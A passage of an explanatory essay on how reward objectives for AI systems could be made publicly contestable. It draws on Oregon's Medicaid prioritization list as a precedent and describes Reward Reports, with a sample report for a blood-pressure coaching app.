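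A commission held public meetings, surveyed about 1,000 residents on how bad different symptoms would be, and ranked treatments by cost-effectiveness. Because dental caps were so cheap, the first list placed them almost level with surgery for ectopic pregnancy, a condition that can kill. After an outcry, the commissioners moved treatments up and down by hand. The final list had 709 lines. Legislators could not reorder them, but they decided how many to fund and chose the first 587. In 1992 the federal government rejected the plan because the survey might undervalue life with a disability, but it approved a revised version the following year.

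Each body checked the others, and all had to act in public. Voters could also remove the legislators, which they cannot do with a reward model. Elected bodies can also rule out a measure without agreeing on a better one, as Congress did when it barred Medicare from using QALY thresholds.

But the process took about four years, whereas developers can change a reward in an afternoon. Legislators also tend to write broad phrases, such as "promote the well-being of pupils", and leave the weights to officials or contractors. Greene and colleagues add that citizens can't meaningfully consent to what they don't understand, and even the ministers responsible for a long sequence of personalized prompts may not understand it.

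### A record that people can contest

People can object to a reward someone else chose only if they know what it is. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposes a document that states what a system optimizes, why its designers chose that, and what they expect to happen. The designers would keep updating it while the system is in use. Existing documents, such as the Model Cards that developers publish with machine-learning models, mostly describe a model at one moment. They don't record what evidence would prove the designers' assumptions wrong.

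A Reward Report has six sections, according to *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023). One covers the intended goal, the performance metrics and the ways the system might fail. Another names the outside bodies that the system deals with and explains how it stays accountable to them. A third includes a log of every change. For the blood-pressure app, the entries might read:

- **Reward:** daily steps, minus a cost for each prompt.
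- **Expectation:** average blood pressure falls within three months.
- **Evidence against:** steps rise but blood pressure doesn't fall.
- **Change in May:** the clinic doubled the cost of a prompt after the patients' panel complained of exhaustion.

A patient who read this could argue that the clinic should measure exhaustion directly, or point out in August that blood pressure hadn't changed. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) recommends writing the first version of a reward report before the system goes into use, so that regulators and the people affected can discuss the goal while it is still easy to change. If OpenAI had written such a report before adding thumbs-up ratings to GPT-4o's training, it would have had to describe how the new signal might fail.

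The proposal doesn't give readers the power to act on a report. A company that writes its own report can leave out awkward evidence or describe its goal as "user value". Gilbert and colleagues wrote their main example about BlenderBot 3, a chatbot made by Meta. Outsiders who write such a report can't see every internal decision. The patients' panel could change the app only because the clinic had agreed to listen to it. A right to demand a reply, or to have a regulator suspend the system, would have to come from a contract or a law.
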